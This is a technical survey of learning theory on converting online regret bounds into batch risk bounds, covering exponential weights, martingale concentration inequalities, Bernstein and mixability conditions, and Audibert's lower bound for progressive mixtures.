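Excess risk is measured against the true f, which does not depend on the noise in the sample. Liautaud and colleagues therefore directly bound how much worse the learner is expected to do than f, instead of using worst-case regret. Their learner represents functions as sums of wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales, and adjusts the coefficients online. With high probability, it reaches the batch rate up to an extra term of order ln² n/n, without knowing s or the noise level. The final predictor is still the average over all rounds, so the slower rate in this problem came from the regret bound, not from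 averaging.

### Threshold functions

A threshold function on the interval from 0 to 1 predicts 1 if x is at least some number a, and 0 otherwise. An opponent can make a deterministic online learner wrong in every round, even though some threshold is right in all of them. The opponent first presents x = 1/2 and announces the label that the learner did not predict. Half of the thresholds remain consistent with that label, and the next input is the midpoint of the interval they occupy. The opponent can repeat this step indefinitely, so the learner's regret after T rounds is T. If the opponent chooses the labels at random, even a randomised learner makes T/2 mistakes on average.

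A batch learner avoids this difficulty. Suppose some threshold labels every example correctly, and the learner outputs any threshold consistent with its n training examples. It can be wrong about a new input only if, among all n + 1 inputs, the new one is the closest to the true threshold on its side. At most two inputs fit that description, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a mistake is at most 2/(n + 1), or about 0.0002 for n = 10,000.

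Thresholds also become learnable online if the learner knows the inputs in advance. They can label T known points in T + 1 ways, so the halving algorithm makes at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes, or 13 for 10,000 points. Converting this to a batch guarantee bounds the expected error at about 0.0013. Littlestone used thresholds as an example in 1988, and Qian and colleagues cite them as the simplest case of the separation they find in logistic regression.

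### Exponential weights without averaging over rounds

For a finite class, the progressive mixture rule averages n + 1 sets of weights, most of which depend on only part of the sample. A simpler method computes exponential weights once, from the total losses on the whole sample, and predicts with the resulting mixture. Researchers often describe this method by its temperature, 1/η, which is the inverse of the learning rate.

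Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson asked in 2013 whether the method achieves the rate ln N/n in expectation at a sufficiently high constant temperature. Earlier positive results relied on a favourable distribution or on inputs fixed in advance. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, published in July, proved that it does for every distribution. For the square loss with predictions and outcomes in [0, b], a temperature of at least 4b² gives

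expected excess risk ≤ (1/η) × ln N/(n + 1).

On [0, 1], the best η the theorem covers is 1/4, which gives a bound of 4 ln N/(n + 1). This is twice the progressive mixture's bound, so the theorem shows that the rate does not require averaging over rounds, but it does not show that dropping the averaging improves the constant. The result extends to other bounded, strongly convex losses that do not change too steeply with the prediction.

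The proof never follows the learner from round to round. It has four steps:

1. Add the new example to the sample, which makes n + 1 examples. Since they are interchangeable, the expected risk equals the expected average loss when the learner predicts each example from the other n.
2. Let pⱼ be the share of function j when the weights depend on all n + 1 examples. Leaving out an example multiplies each share by exp(η × loss on that example), before rescaling. The new shares qⱼ therefore favour functions that do badly on the missing example.
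3. Show that the curvature of the loss compensates for this. On the missing example, the loss of the mixture with shares qⱼ is at most the average of the individual losses with shares pⱼ.
4. Add up over the examples. The total is at most the average of the functions' total losses with shares pⱼ, which for exponential weights exceeds the smallest total loss by at most ln N/η. Dividing by n + 1 gives the theorem.

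The third step limits the temperature. Suppose two functions have equal shares pⱼ and errors of 0 and 1 on the missing example, so their average loss is 0.5. With η = 1/4, the second function's share rises to 0.56 and the mixture's loss is 0.32. With η = 4, its share rises to 0.98 and the mixture's loss is 0.96, which is too high.

For the general case, let v be the size of a function's error and r the square root of the average squared error with shares pⱼ. The quantity exp(ηv²)/(v + r) decreases in v as long as 2ηv(v + r) ≤ 1, which always holds when η ≤ 1/(4b²) because neither v nor r exceeds b. From this, Høgsgaard and colleagues deduce that the average of v with shares qⱼ is at most r, as the third step requires. A cruder argument applies Jensen's inequality to the shares qⱼ and loses a factor of exp(ηb²). With b = 1 and η = 1/4, the resulting bound would stay 28% above the best function's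 risk however large the sample.

Høgsgaard and colleagues credit conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 for the proof idea, particularly the square-loss version of the third step.

The theorem leaves only a range of constant temperatures undecided. For the square loss on [0, 1], the position is:

| Temperature | Does it achieve order ln N/n in expectation? |
|---|---|
| Below a small constant | No |
| Between that constant and 4 | Unknown |
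| Any constant from 4 upwards | Yes |
| Growing without limit as n grows | No |

Lecué and Mendelson proved the failure at low temperatures, where the method behaves much like empirical risk minimisation and shares its weakness. At high temperatures, many slightly inferior functions together keep too much weight. Suppose the outcome is always 0, one function predicts 0, and the other N − 1 all predict a, where a² = ln(N − 1)/(ηn). The inferior functions together then have half the total weight, so the learner predicts a/2 and its excess risk is a²/4. With N = 101 and n = 10,000, this is 0.0005 at temperature 4 and 0.012 at temperature 100. All these results concern the average over samples, and at every temperature the method [can still fail on particular samples](#).

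### When the distribution stays fixed

The rates so far are uniform, meaning they describe the hardest distribution for each sample size. The two constant functions in the earlier example, whose risks differed by 0.01, were hard to tell apart with 10,000 examples, but a million would be enough. A universal rate instead holds the distribution and the class fixed as n grows, and its constants may depend on both. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) compares the two standards for the square loss on [0, 1].

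For a finite class, the best universal rate is exponential, and empirical risk minimisation achieves it. Let Δ be the gap between the smallest risk in the class and the next smallest. The probability that empirical risk minimisation chooses an inferior function is at most N exp(−Δ²n/8). With N = 100 and Δ = 0.1, this is 0.0004 for 10,000 examples and about one in a billion for 20,000. Its uniform rate is slow because the worst-case gap shrinks like 1/√n, which keeps Δ²n from growing. Unaveraged exponential weights at a constant temperature also have an exponential universal rate, since the weight of every inferior function shrinks exponentially.

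Averaging over all rounds prevents this. Suppose that x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the class has two functions, which agree at 0 and predict 0 and 1 respectively at x = 1. One of them is always right. Before seeing any data, the learner's prediction at x = 1 must be wrong by at least ½ for one of the two. That first prediction has a share of 1/(n + 1) in the final average, and later predictions cannot cancel its error because they all lie between 0 and 1. The expected excess risk is therefore at least

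1/(8(n + 1)²).

For n = 100 this is about 0.00001. Empirical risk minimisation can go wrong in this example only if all 100 inputs are 0, which has probability about 10⁻³⁰. Leaving the first b rounds out of the average, for any fixed b, does not solve the problem. With probability 2⁻ᵇ the learner has still seen only zeros when the averaging starts, so the lower bound is smaller but still shrinks only like 1/n².

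The number of skipped rounds has to grow with the sample. If the learner discards the predictors from the first half of the rounds, each remaining one has seen at least n/2 examples. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that the progressive mixture then has an exponential universal rate, but they leave open whether it keeps the uniform rate ln N/n in expectation. At constant temperatures of 4 or more, the July theorem implies that it does, because the theorem bounds the expected excess risk of each remaining predictor by about 2 ln N/(ηn), and the same bound holds for their average by Jensen's inequality.

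At those temperatures, unaveraged exponential weights also meet both standards in expectation, and [Q-aggregation](#) meets them with high probability. The two standards can conflict for infinite classes. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a countably infinite class and a family of distributions for which one algorithm has the best uniform rate and another has an exponential universal rate, but no algorithm has both.

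## When does the conversion also hold with high probability?

For a bounded loss, a regret bound limits the excess risk with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, as well as on average. The simplest proof adds a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), which is far larger than a fast rate. The term shrinks to order ln(1/δ)/n if every predictor that is nearly as good as the best one also has nearly the same loss as the best one on most examples. Strongly convex and exp-concave losses have this property when the class is convex and the learner is proper.

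### The gap between losses and risks

On a particular sample, the learner may be lucky and have smaller losses than its predictors' risks would suggest. Let g be the member of the reference class with the smallest risk, and let hₜ be the learner's predictor at the start of round t. The learner's excess loss in that round is

Zₜ = ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ) − ℓ(g(xₜ), yₜ).

Given the earlier examples, its expected value is the excess risk rₜ = R(hₜ) − R(g). Write Dₜ = rₜ − Zₜ for the gap between the two. The excess losses add up to at most the regret bound Reg(n), so

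Σ rₜ = Σ Zₜ + Σ Dₜ ≤ Reg(n) + Σ Dₜ.

For a convex loss, the excess risk of the averaged predictor h̄ is at most Σ rₜ divided by n. The remaining step is to bound the sum of the gaps.

The gaps are not independent, because hₜ depends on the earlier examples. But the expected value of Dₜ given those examples is always zero. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and its running total is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who varies the stakes but always bets at fair odds.

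The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds such a sum when each term has a limited range. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each gap lies in an interval of length 2, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the expected value of exp(sDₜ), given the past, to exp(s²/2). Multiplying over n rounds gives exp(ns²/2). By Markov's inequality, the sum of the gaps reaches a with probability at most exp(ns²/2 − sa), which is exp(−a²/(2n)) at the best choice, s = a/n. Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

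excess risk of h̄ ≤ Reg(n)/n + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used the same inequality to bound the averaged predictor's risk by the learner's average loss on the sample plus a term of this order. Both versions hold for proper and improper learners.

The table compares the terms for 16 experts and δ = 0.01. The constant regret is the Aggregating Algorithm's bound of 1.39 for the square loss on [0, 1].

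| Sample size n | Regret term, general convex loss | Regret term, constant regret | Azuma–Hoeffding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.00014 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0000014 | 0.0030 |

When regret is of order √n, the extra term has the same order as the regret term, so it doesn't change the rate. When regret is constant, the extra term is about 200 times larger than the regret term at n = 10,000 and 2,000 times larger at n = 1,000,000. The high-probability bound then has a slow rate, however small the regret is.

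### Using the variance

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality allows for gaps that are always as large as their range permits. An inequality that David Freedman published in 1975 takes account of their variance. Let V be the sum over rounds of the variance of Dₜ given the earlier examples. If no gap exceeds b, the probability that the gaps add up to at least s while V is at most v is no more than

exp(−s²/(2v + 2bs/3)).

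With 10,000 rounds, b = 2 and δ = 0.01, the sum can reach about 307 if the variance is 1 per round, but only about 13 if it is 0.001 per round.

Freedman's inequality doesn't guarantee a fast rate by itself. As *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) points out, its variance term is still of order 1/√n in the worst case. A fast rate requires the variance to fall as the learner improves. The Bernstein condition ensures this by requiring, for some constant C and every member f of the class,

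E[(loss of f − loss of g)²] ≤ C × (R(f) − R(g)).

Suppose the class contains every constant forecast between 0 and 1, the loss is the square loss, and the true chance of rain is m. The best forecast is m, and the excess risk of a forecast p is (p − m)². The excess loss on outcome y is (p − m)(p + m − 2y), whose square is at most 4(p − m)². The condition therefore holds with C = 4.

It fails if the class contains only the forecasts 0 and 1. When the chance of rain is 0.505, the forecast 0 has an excess risk of only 0.01, but its loss differs from the forecast 1's by 1 every day. C would therefore have to be at least 100, and the required C grows without limit as the chance of rain approaches ½.

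The condition concerns the difference between two losses, which can vary much less than either loss. Over 10,000 days with a 0.4 chance of rain, the average losses of the forecasts 0.40 and 0.41 each typically differ from their expected values by about 0.001. These errors nearly cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference is typically off by only 0.0001. Kakade and Tewari stress in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms* that the proof has to track this difference, because the learner's average loss and the comparator's generally converge no faster than 1/√n separately.

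### When some predictor is perfect

The Bernstein condition holds without any curvature if some member of the class predicts perfectly. That member's loss is always zero, so the excess loss is the learner's loss. This loss is between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the loss itself, and the condition holds with C = 1. This is also true for improper learners, because no predictor has a lower risk than a perfect one.

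According to van der Hoeven and colleagues, Littlestone's 1989 conversion gives the best possible high-probability bound for yes-or-no prediction in this case. It tests predictors on further examples, which is very effective when a perfect score is possible, because a predictor that errs 1% of the time has only about a 0.00004 probability of making no mistakes on 1,000 new examples.

Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, apply Freedman's inequality to the learner's own losses, without a separate set of test examples. If the learner's total loss on the sample is M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average risk of its predictors is at most

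(M + 2√(Ma) + 36a)/n, where a = ln((M + 3)/δ).

This bound is of order 1/n when M stays constant. For example, the halving algorithm with 16 experts, one of them perfect, makes at most four mistakes, so M ≤ 4. For δ = 0.01 and a million examples, the bound is then 0.00025, compared with about 0.0015 from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. With 10,000 examples, it is weaker than Azuma–Hoeffding, at 0.025 against 0.016, because of its constant 36. For losses that do not allow averaging, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile also show how to choose a single predictor from the run, at a rate of order (ln n)²/n.

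If the best predictor makes mistakes at a steady rate, M grows in proportion to n, and the middle term is again of order 1/√n. A fast rate for noisy data therefore needs another source of small variance.

### Strongly convex losses

Kakade and Tewari obtain the small variance from the curvature of the loss. A list of parameters θ describes each predictor, and the permitted values of θ form a convex set. Losses lie between 0 and B. For every example, the loss must also meet two requirements as a function of θ:

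- It is Lipschitz with constant L, so moving θ by a distance u changes the loss by at most Lu.
- It is ν-strongly convex, so at the midpoint of two parameter lists a distance u apart, the loss is lower than the average of the two losses by at least νu²/8.

The proof first establishes the Bernstein condition. Let u be the distance between the learner's θₜ and the best θ. By the Lipschitz property, the squared excess loss is at most L²u². By strong convexity, the risk at the midpoint is at most R(g) + rₜ/2 − νu²/8. The midpoint belongs to the class, so its risk is at least R(g), and u² is therefore at most 4rₜ/ν. Combining these facts gives

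variance of Dₜ ≤ C rₜ, with C = 4L²/ν.

The midpoint step needs a proper learner. If θₜ were outside the class, the midpoint could also be outside it and have lower risk than g, so [the argument fails for averaged mixtures](#) over a finite class.

Let S = Σ rₜ be the total excess risk, so that V ≤ CS. Freedman's inequality works with a fixed limit on V, but here the limit depends on the sample. Kakade and Tewari divide the possible values of √V into ranges, each ending at 1.2 times the previous limit, and apply the inequality to each one. Adding up the failure probabilities multiplies δ by at most 4 ln n. With probability at least 1 − 4δ ln n,

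S ≤ Reg(n) + max{2√(CSa), 6Ba}, where a = ln(1/δ).

S appears on both sides, but only under a square root on the right, so a large S would contradict the inequality. If the second term in the maximum is the larger one, S is at most Reg(n) + 6Ba. Otherwise √S satisfies the quadratic inequality

(√S)² − 2√(Ca) √S − Reg(n) ≤ 0,

so √S is at most the larger root, √(Ca) + √(Ca + Reg(n)). Squaring this and simplifying gives S ≤ Reg(n) + 2√(Ca Reg(n)) + 4Ca. Covering both cases and dividing by n,

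excess risk of h̄ ≤ (Reg(n) + 2√(Ca Reg(n)) + max{4C, 6B} a)/n.

If regret is of order ln n, the first term is of order (ln n)/n and the others are smaller for fixed δ, so the bound has no term of order 1/√n.

For constant forecasts between 0 and 1 under the square loss, L = 2, ν = 2 and B = 1, so C = 8. An online algorithm that Kakade and Tewari cite has regret of at most 1 + ln n in this case. With a total failure probability of 0.01, the bounds on excess risk are:

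| Sample size n | From Azuma–Hoeffding | From Kakade and Tewari |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.00035 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00030 | 0.0000038 |

The constants are large enough to cancel the benefit at n = 10,000, but the faster rate soon outweighs them.

Kakade and Tewari also apply the theorem to Pegasos, an algorithm for training support vector machines. These are linear classifiers that minimise the average hinge loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|². The hinge loss has no curvature, so all the strong convexity comes from the penalty. At each step, Pegasos draws a random part of the training data and adjusts θ. For small λ and inputs of length at most 1, the averaged θ comes within order ln(T/δ)/(λT) of the minimum after T steps. This settled a question that the inventors of Pegasos had left open, since their guarantee held only on average. The bound applies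 to the penalised loss on the training data and weakens as λ gets smaller.

### Exp-concave losses

Requiring strong convexity in θ excludes ordinary linear regression, because the square loss of the prediction θ·x does not change when θ moves at right angles to x. The square loss is still exp-concave on a bounded range. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, extends the argument to any η-exp-concave loss, provided that the class is convex and has a best member g, and that no two members' losses on the same example differ by more than B.

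A short calculation shows where the small variance comes from. Let X be the loss of some member f minus that of g on a new example. Mix a small share ε of f into g. By exp-concavity, the mixture's loss is lower than g's by at least

(1/η) ln(1 + ε(exp(−ηX) − 1)),

which is about (ε/η)(exp(−ηX) − 1) for small ε. A negative value means that the loss may rise. The mixture belongs to the convex class, so its risk cannot be lower than g's, and the expected reduction cannot be positive. Therefore

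E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1.

When X is bounded, exp(−ηX) exceeds 1 − ηX by at least a fixed multiple of X². So if E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1, then E[X] must be at least a fixed multiple of E[X²]. Mehta proves that E[X²] ≤ 4(1/η + B) E[X], which is the Bernstein condition with C = 4(1/η + B).

The rest of Kakade and Tewari's proof then carries over. With probability at least 1 − δ, for n ≥ 3,

excess risk of h̄ ≤ (Reg(n) + 2√(Ca Reg(n)) + 4Ca)/n, where now a = ln(4 ln n/δ).

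The conversion adds only a term in ln ln n, but Reg(n) usually contains a factor of ln n. Exponential weights over a convex class with d parameters have regret at most d(1 + ln(n + 1))/η, so for fixed η and B the bound is of order (d ln n + ln(1/δ))/n, apart from the ln ln n term. With d = 10, η = ½, B = 1, δ = 0.01 and a million examples, the bound is about 0.0011, a third of the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. Mehta's paper also contains a batch method with a bound of order d ln(1/δ)/n, which has no ln n factor but multiplies d by ln(1/δ).

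The bound uses the regret on the sample, which can be much smaller than the worst-case regret. If some member of the class has zero loss and the loss function is smooth, Online Newton Step has constant regret, and the excess risk shrinks like (ln ln n)/n.

Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin had earlier obtained a similar high-probability rate for Online Newton Step alone, whereas Mehta's theorem applies to any online learner that stays in the class. The theorem does not give the rate ln N/n for a finite class of N functions, because such a class is not convex. The learner could instead compete with all mixtures of the N functions, but these have N − 1 parameters, so the bound would grow with N rather than ln N.

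### Stochastic mixability

The inequality E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1 is also useful as a condition in its own right. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2012), in *Mixability in Statistical Learning*, call a combination of loss, class and distribution η-stochastically mixable if some member g of the class satisfies

E[exp(−η × (loss of f − loss of g))] ≤ 1 for every member f.

It is stochastically mixable if this holds for some η > 0. By Jensen's inequality, g then has the smallest risk in the class. Mehta calls the same inequality the central condition.

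Equivalently, the risk of g must be at most the expected mixture loss for every weighting of the class. Ordinary mixability requires some prediction to do at least as well as the mixture loss on every outcome. The stochastic version requires this only on average over one distribution, but the predictor must belong to the class.

Consider again the class with only the forecasts 0 and 1, and let the chance of rain p be above ½. The forecast 1 is better, and the excess loss of the forecast 0 is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The condition becomes

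p exp(−η) + (1 − p) exp(η) ≤ 1,

which holds exactly when η ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)). The largest η is about 2.2 at p = 0.9, 0.02 at p = 0.505 and zero at p = ½. These figures are the same for the square loss and the 0-1 loss. The 0-1 loss is not mixable, yet the condition holds at p = 0.9. The square loss is mixable, yet the condition fails at p = ½, where the two forecasts tie for the smallest risk. Van Erven and colleagues prove that such ties rule out stochastic mixability unless the tied predictors have the same loss on almost every example.

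Van Erven and colleagues show that, under technical conditions on the loss, a class containing every function from inputs to predictions is η-stochastically mixable for every distribution if and only if the loss is η-mixable. A learner restricted to this class can be as flexible as the Aggregating Algorithm.

For the 0-1 loss, stochastic mixability reduces to the most favourable case of a condition that Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced for classification. Their margin condition states that, for some c > 0 and κ ≥ 1,

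R(f) − R(g) ≥ c × (probability that f and g disagree)^κ.

Suppose the chance of rain is always either below 10% or above 90%, depending on the input, and g always predicts the likelier outcome. Wherever f disagrees with g, f is wrong at least 80 percentage points more often than g, so the condition holds with κ = 1 and c = 0.8. For general bounded losses, the squared excess loss replaces disagreement. Stochastic mixability is then equivalent to the case κ = 1, which is the Bernstein condition.

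This condition leads to fast rates because a worse predictor rarely matches or beats a better one's total loss by chance. By Markov's inequality, the probability that f has a total loss no larger than g's on n examples is at most the nth power of E[exp(−sX)], for any s > 0. In the two-forecast example with p = 0.9, the best s makes this bound 0.6ⁿ, or about 0.00004 for 20 examples. For any bounded loss, stochastic mixability gives an upper bound of exp(−knr), where r is the excess risk of f and k is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, empirical risk minimisation over N predictors therefore selects one with excess risk at most ln(N/δ)/(kn). Without the condition, Hoeffding's inequality gives only exp(−nr²/2), and the bound on excess risk rises to √(2 ln(N/δ)/n).

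For κ above 1, the rate falls between slow and fast. Mehta shows that empirical risk minimisation on a finite class then has a rate of order n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), up to logarithms. At κ = 2 this is n^(−2/3), or about 0.002 for 10,000 examples. In the analysis of van Erven and colleagues, these cases correspond to a rate η that must shrink to zero as the class includes predictors closer and closer to the best.

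### Bounding an exponential moment directly

Work on learning from demonstrations uses Freedman's inequality and also shows a way to avoid it. The learner sees questions with a demonstrator's answers and must answer new questions well, without feedback on its own answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) measures how far the learner falls short of the best possible answer. This shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most its mean, and Freedman's inequality applies as in the perfect-predictor case. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also uses Freedman's inequality to convert its online guarantees, for problems where each question has a set of acceptable answers.

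*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, by Chakraborty and Ma, instead compares the learner with a demonstrator who may make mistakes. The learner gives k ≥ 2 answers to each question, and only the best one counts. It knows that one of N scoring rules applies, but not which one. The learner's shortfall is negative whenever it beats the demonstrator, so gains and losses can cancel. The average shortfall can then be zero while its variance is large, so the Bernstein condition fails. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality still applies but gives a slow rate.

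Chakraborty and Ma use the learner's own weight updates to get around this. The method is easiest to follow with k = 2 and scores of 0 or 1. The learner keeps a weight on each scoring rule, starting at 1, and updates it as follows:

- If only the demonstrator scores under a rule, multiply its weight by 3/2.
- If only the learner scores, multiply the weight by 3/4.
- Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

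The learner first picks the answer that scores under rules with the greatest total weight, then picks a second answer that adds the most weight to that total. The rules under which only the learner scores therefore have at least twice the weight of those under which only the demonstrator scores. So the total weight never exceeds N, and neither does the weight of any single rule.

Now fix the true scoring rule. Let Yₜ be the shortfall in round t, which is 1, 0 or −1, and let mₜ be its expected value given the earlier rounds. Dividing 1 by the factor that multiplies the rule's weight gives 2/3, 1 or 4/3, which is exactly 1 − Yₜ/3. The expected value of this quantity is 1 − mₜ/3, which is at most exp(−mₜ/3). The process

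exp((m₁ + ... + mₜ)/3) / (weight of the true rule after round t)

is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1, so its expected value never exceeds 1. Since the weight is at most N,

E[exp(Σ mₜ/3)] ≤ N.

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected shortfalls add up to at most 3 ln N + 3 ln(1/δ). Dividing by n gives a fast rate for a learner that answers each new question with the predictor from a randomly chosen round. With N = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0028, whereas combining the regret bound with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives about 0.031.

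The proof need not separately bound the difference between actual and expected shortfalls, because the unequal factors replace small variance in the argument. If the learner fell behind and moved ahead equally often, the logarithm of the true rule's weight would rise by about 0.06 on average in each such round. This cannot continue for long, because the logarithm cannot exceed ln N.

For general k and scores anywhere between 0 and 1, the bound is

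(3 ln N/ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1)/n.

The bound applies to a scoring rule fixed before the sample is drawn. Extending it to all N rules at once requires replacing δ with δ/N, which adds 3 ln N to the numerator.

The method requires that the learner be allowed at least two answers. Suppose a question has two candidate answers and the demonstrator gives the correct one slightly more than half the time. A learner allowed two answers can give both, but a learner allowed only one must work out which the demonstrator favours, and the number of demonstrations this takes grows like the inverse square of the demonstrator's advantage. Chakraborty and Ma prove that no method can avoid the slow rate in general when the learner gives a single answer and the demonstrator is imperfect.

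## Why does the fast rate fail with high probability for averaged mixtures?

Depending on the training sample, an averaged mixture can predict much better than every expert or worse than the best one. The good samples lower its expected excess risk but do not reduce its excess risk on the bad ones. The progressive mixture rule has an expected excess risk of at most order 1/n, yet its excess risk is of order 1/√n on a small fraction of samples. For exponential weights without averaging over rounds, the fraction of bad samples can stay fixed as n grows.

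### Audibert's theorem

The previous section's fast high-probability bounds for curved losses do not cover mixtures over a finite class. In 2007, Audibert proved that the progressive mixture rule has no such bound.

The theorem concerns exp-concave losses that treat outcomes symmetrically around a central value, such as the square loss on a bounded interval. Let B be the largest possible difference between the losses of two predictions on the same outcome. The theorem has an upper and a lower bound:

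- For every distribution and every δ, the excess risk is at most B√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n + 1)) + ln N/(η(n + 1)) with probability at least 1 − δ.
- For a certain pair of constant predictors and every large enough n, there are a distribution and a probability ε > 0 such that the excess risk is at least c√(ln(e/ε)/n) with probability at least ε. Here e is about 2.718, and the constant c > 0 does not depend on n.

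The probability ε may shrink as n grows. Audibert gives the full proof in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*. There, ε is at least n^(−C) for some constant C, and the excess risk on the bad samples is at least of order √(ln n/n).

Such rare events still rule out a fast high-probability bound. A fast bound would be of order ln(N/δ)/n, which grows only slowly as δ falls. At δ = n^(−C), ln(1/δ) is C ln n, so for two predictors the bound would be of order ln n/n. The excess risk in these events is larger by a factor of order √(n/ln n), which grows with n and is about 33 for n = 10,000.

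The theorem also covers the progressive indirect mixture rule, so the Aggregating Algorithm's substitution function does not solve the problem. Audibert found it surprising that a method with the best possible expected rate could have such large deviations. Deviations matter in finance, for example, because a bank has to set money aside for the losses it might incur and cannot work out how much from a low average loss.

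### Two constant predictors

Suppose that the label is 1 with probability (1 + γ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and that the class contains only the constant predictors 1 and −1. At γ = 0.01, the label is 1 with probability 0.505, as in the earlier example of choosing between two functions. Under the square loss, a constant prediction c has a risk of c² − 2γc + 1. The better predictor, 1, has a risk of 2 − 2γ, so the excess risk of c is

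c² − 1 + 2γ(1 − c).

The progressive mixture also predicts a constant here. If the better predictor's share, averaged over the rounds, is p, then c = 2p − 1 and the excess risk is

4(1 − p)(γ − p).

For p below 1, this is positive only if p is below γ. The mixture therefore does worse than the better predictor only if that predictor's average share is below 1%.

| Average share p of the better predictor | Prediction c | Excess risk at γ = 0.01 |
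|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.040 |
| 0.005 | −0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.324 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.356 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

On an interval of length 2, the square loss is exp-concave up to η = 1/8. The bound on the expected excess risk is then 8 ln 2/(n + 1), or 0.00055 for n = 10,000. If the algorithm puts its weight on the wrong predictor in nearly every round, the excess risk is about 0.04, roughly 70 times that bound. Audibert's upper bound, which holds for 99% of samples, is 0.13, so it allows an excess risk this large.

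The negative values in the table are much larger in magnitude than the positive ones. A prediction of 0 has a loss of 1 whichever label appears, while each constant predictor has a loss of 4 about half the time. The mixture therefore beats both predictors by almost 1 whenever the average is near 0. Averaged over all samples of size 10,000, its excess risk is about −0.42. The bound on the expectation holds easily, but we can infer little from it about the samples on which the excess risk is 0.04.

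### The random walk behind the bad samples

The shares depend only on how far one label is ahead of the other. Let S be the number of 1s so far minus the number of −1s. Each label of 1 raises the wrong predictor's total loss by 4 and leaves the better predictor's unchanged, and each label of −1 does the reverse. With η = 1/8, the better predictor's share is therefore

1/(1 + exp(−S/2)).

This share is 0.7% when −1 is ahead by 10 and 0.005% when it is ahead by 20. As the labels arrive, S follows a random walk that drifts upwards by γ per round. After 10,000 rounds, S is below zero on about 16% of samples, as in the earlier example.

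The mixture averages over the whole run, so the average is bad only if the walk falls below zero almost at once and stays there for nearly all 10,000 rounds. By the arcsine law, a fair random walk has about a 6% chance of spending less than 1% of its time above zero. The upward drift reduces this chance, and a continuous approximation to the walk gives a positive excess risk on between 1% and 2% of samples.

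The excess risk exceeds 0.01 on about 1% of samples. A fast bound of 8 ln(2/δ)/(n + 1), which has the same constant as the bound on the expectation, would allow only 0.004 at δ = 0.01. A larger constant could make the bound hold at this sample size, but by Audibert's theorem no constant is large enough for every n.

For larger n, let γ = 1/√n. The excess risk on a bad sample is then of order 1/√n. For a sample to be bad, the walk must now spend less than a fraction 1/√n of its time above zero, which has probability of order n^(−1/4). Bad samples therefore contribute an amount of order n^(−3/4) to the expected excess risk, and for large n this is more than the entire bound of order 1/n. With a million examples and γ = 0.001, they contribute about 0.000011, twice the bound of 0.0000055. The bound on the expectation holds only because negative excess risks on other samples outweigh this contribution.

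### How the proof bounds the probability

Audibert works with a more extreme event whose probability is easier to bound. Let τ be slightly more than ln n/(4η), or 20 in the example. The event is that −1 is ahead by at least τ after round τ and every later round. The first τ labels must then all be −1, and from that point on the better predictor's share never exceeds 1/(n + 1).

For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, this event has a probability of only about one in a billion. The mixture's prediction is then almost exactly −1 and its excess risk is about 0.039. To show that the probability falls no faster than a power of 1/n, Audibert proceeds as follows:

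1. Require the first 2τ labels all to be −1. This has a probability of about 2^(−2τ), which is a power of 1/n because τ grows like ln n.
2. Require the walk never to rise by more than τ afterwards. For a fair coin, a reflection argument gives a probability of order τ/√n, even if the walk must also end within about √n of where it was after step 1.
3. Correct for the bias of the coin. A sequence with nearly equal numbers of 1s and −1s is less likely under the biased coin, by a factor of roughly exp(−γ²n/2). With γ of order √(ln n/n), this is another power of 1/n.

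The third step sets γ slightly larger than 1/√n, which makes the bad samples rarer and their excess risk larger, and lets the proof cover indirect mixtures. On the bad event, the ordinary mixture's prediction is within order ln n/n of the wrong predictor. For an indirect mixture, the proof bounds the loss on the label −1 instead of the prediction itself. The square loss is flat near its minimum, so when the loss is within order ln n/n of that minimum, the prediction can be as far as order √(ln n/n) from the wrong predictor. That shift can reduce the excess risk by the same order, but a large enough γ outweighs the reduction.

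The usual techniques for proving lower bounds would not have worked, because they apply to every learner, and Audibert knew of another method that reaches the fast rate with high probability for the same problem. The proof therefore has to use the particular way a progressive mixture depends on the order of the labels. Audibert concludes that progressive mixtures overfit the data.

### Why repeating the run does not help

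Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average into a high-probability bound only when the excess risk cannot be negative. An improper learner's excess risk can be negative, so a small expected value may not guarantee a small excess risk on even half of all samples. Suppose a learner's excess risk is 0.01 on 99% of samples and −0.98 on the remaining 1%. Its expected excess risk is 0.0099 − 0.0098 = 0.0001, but its excess risk on 99% of samples is 100 times as large.

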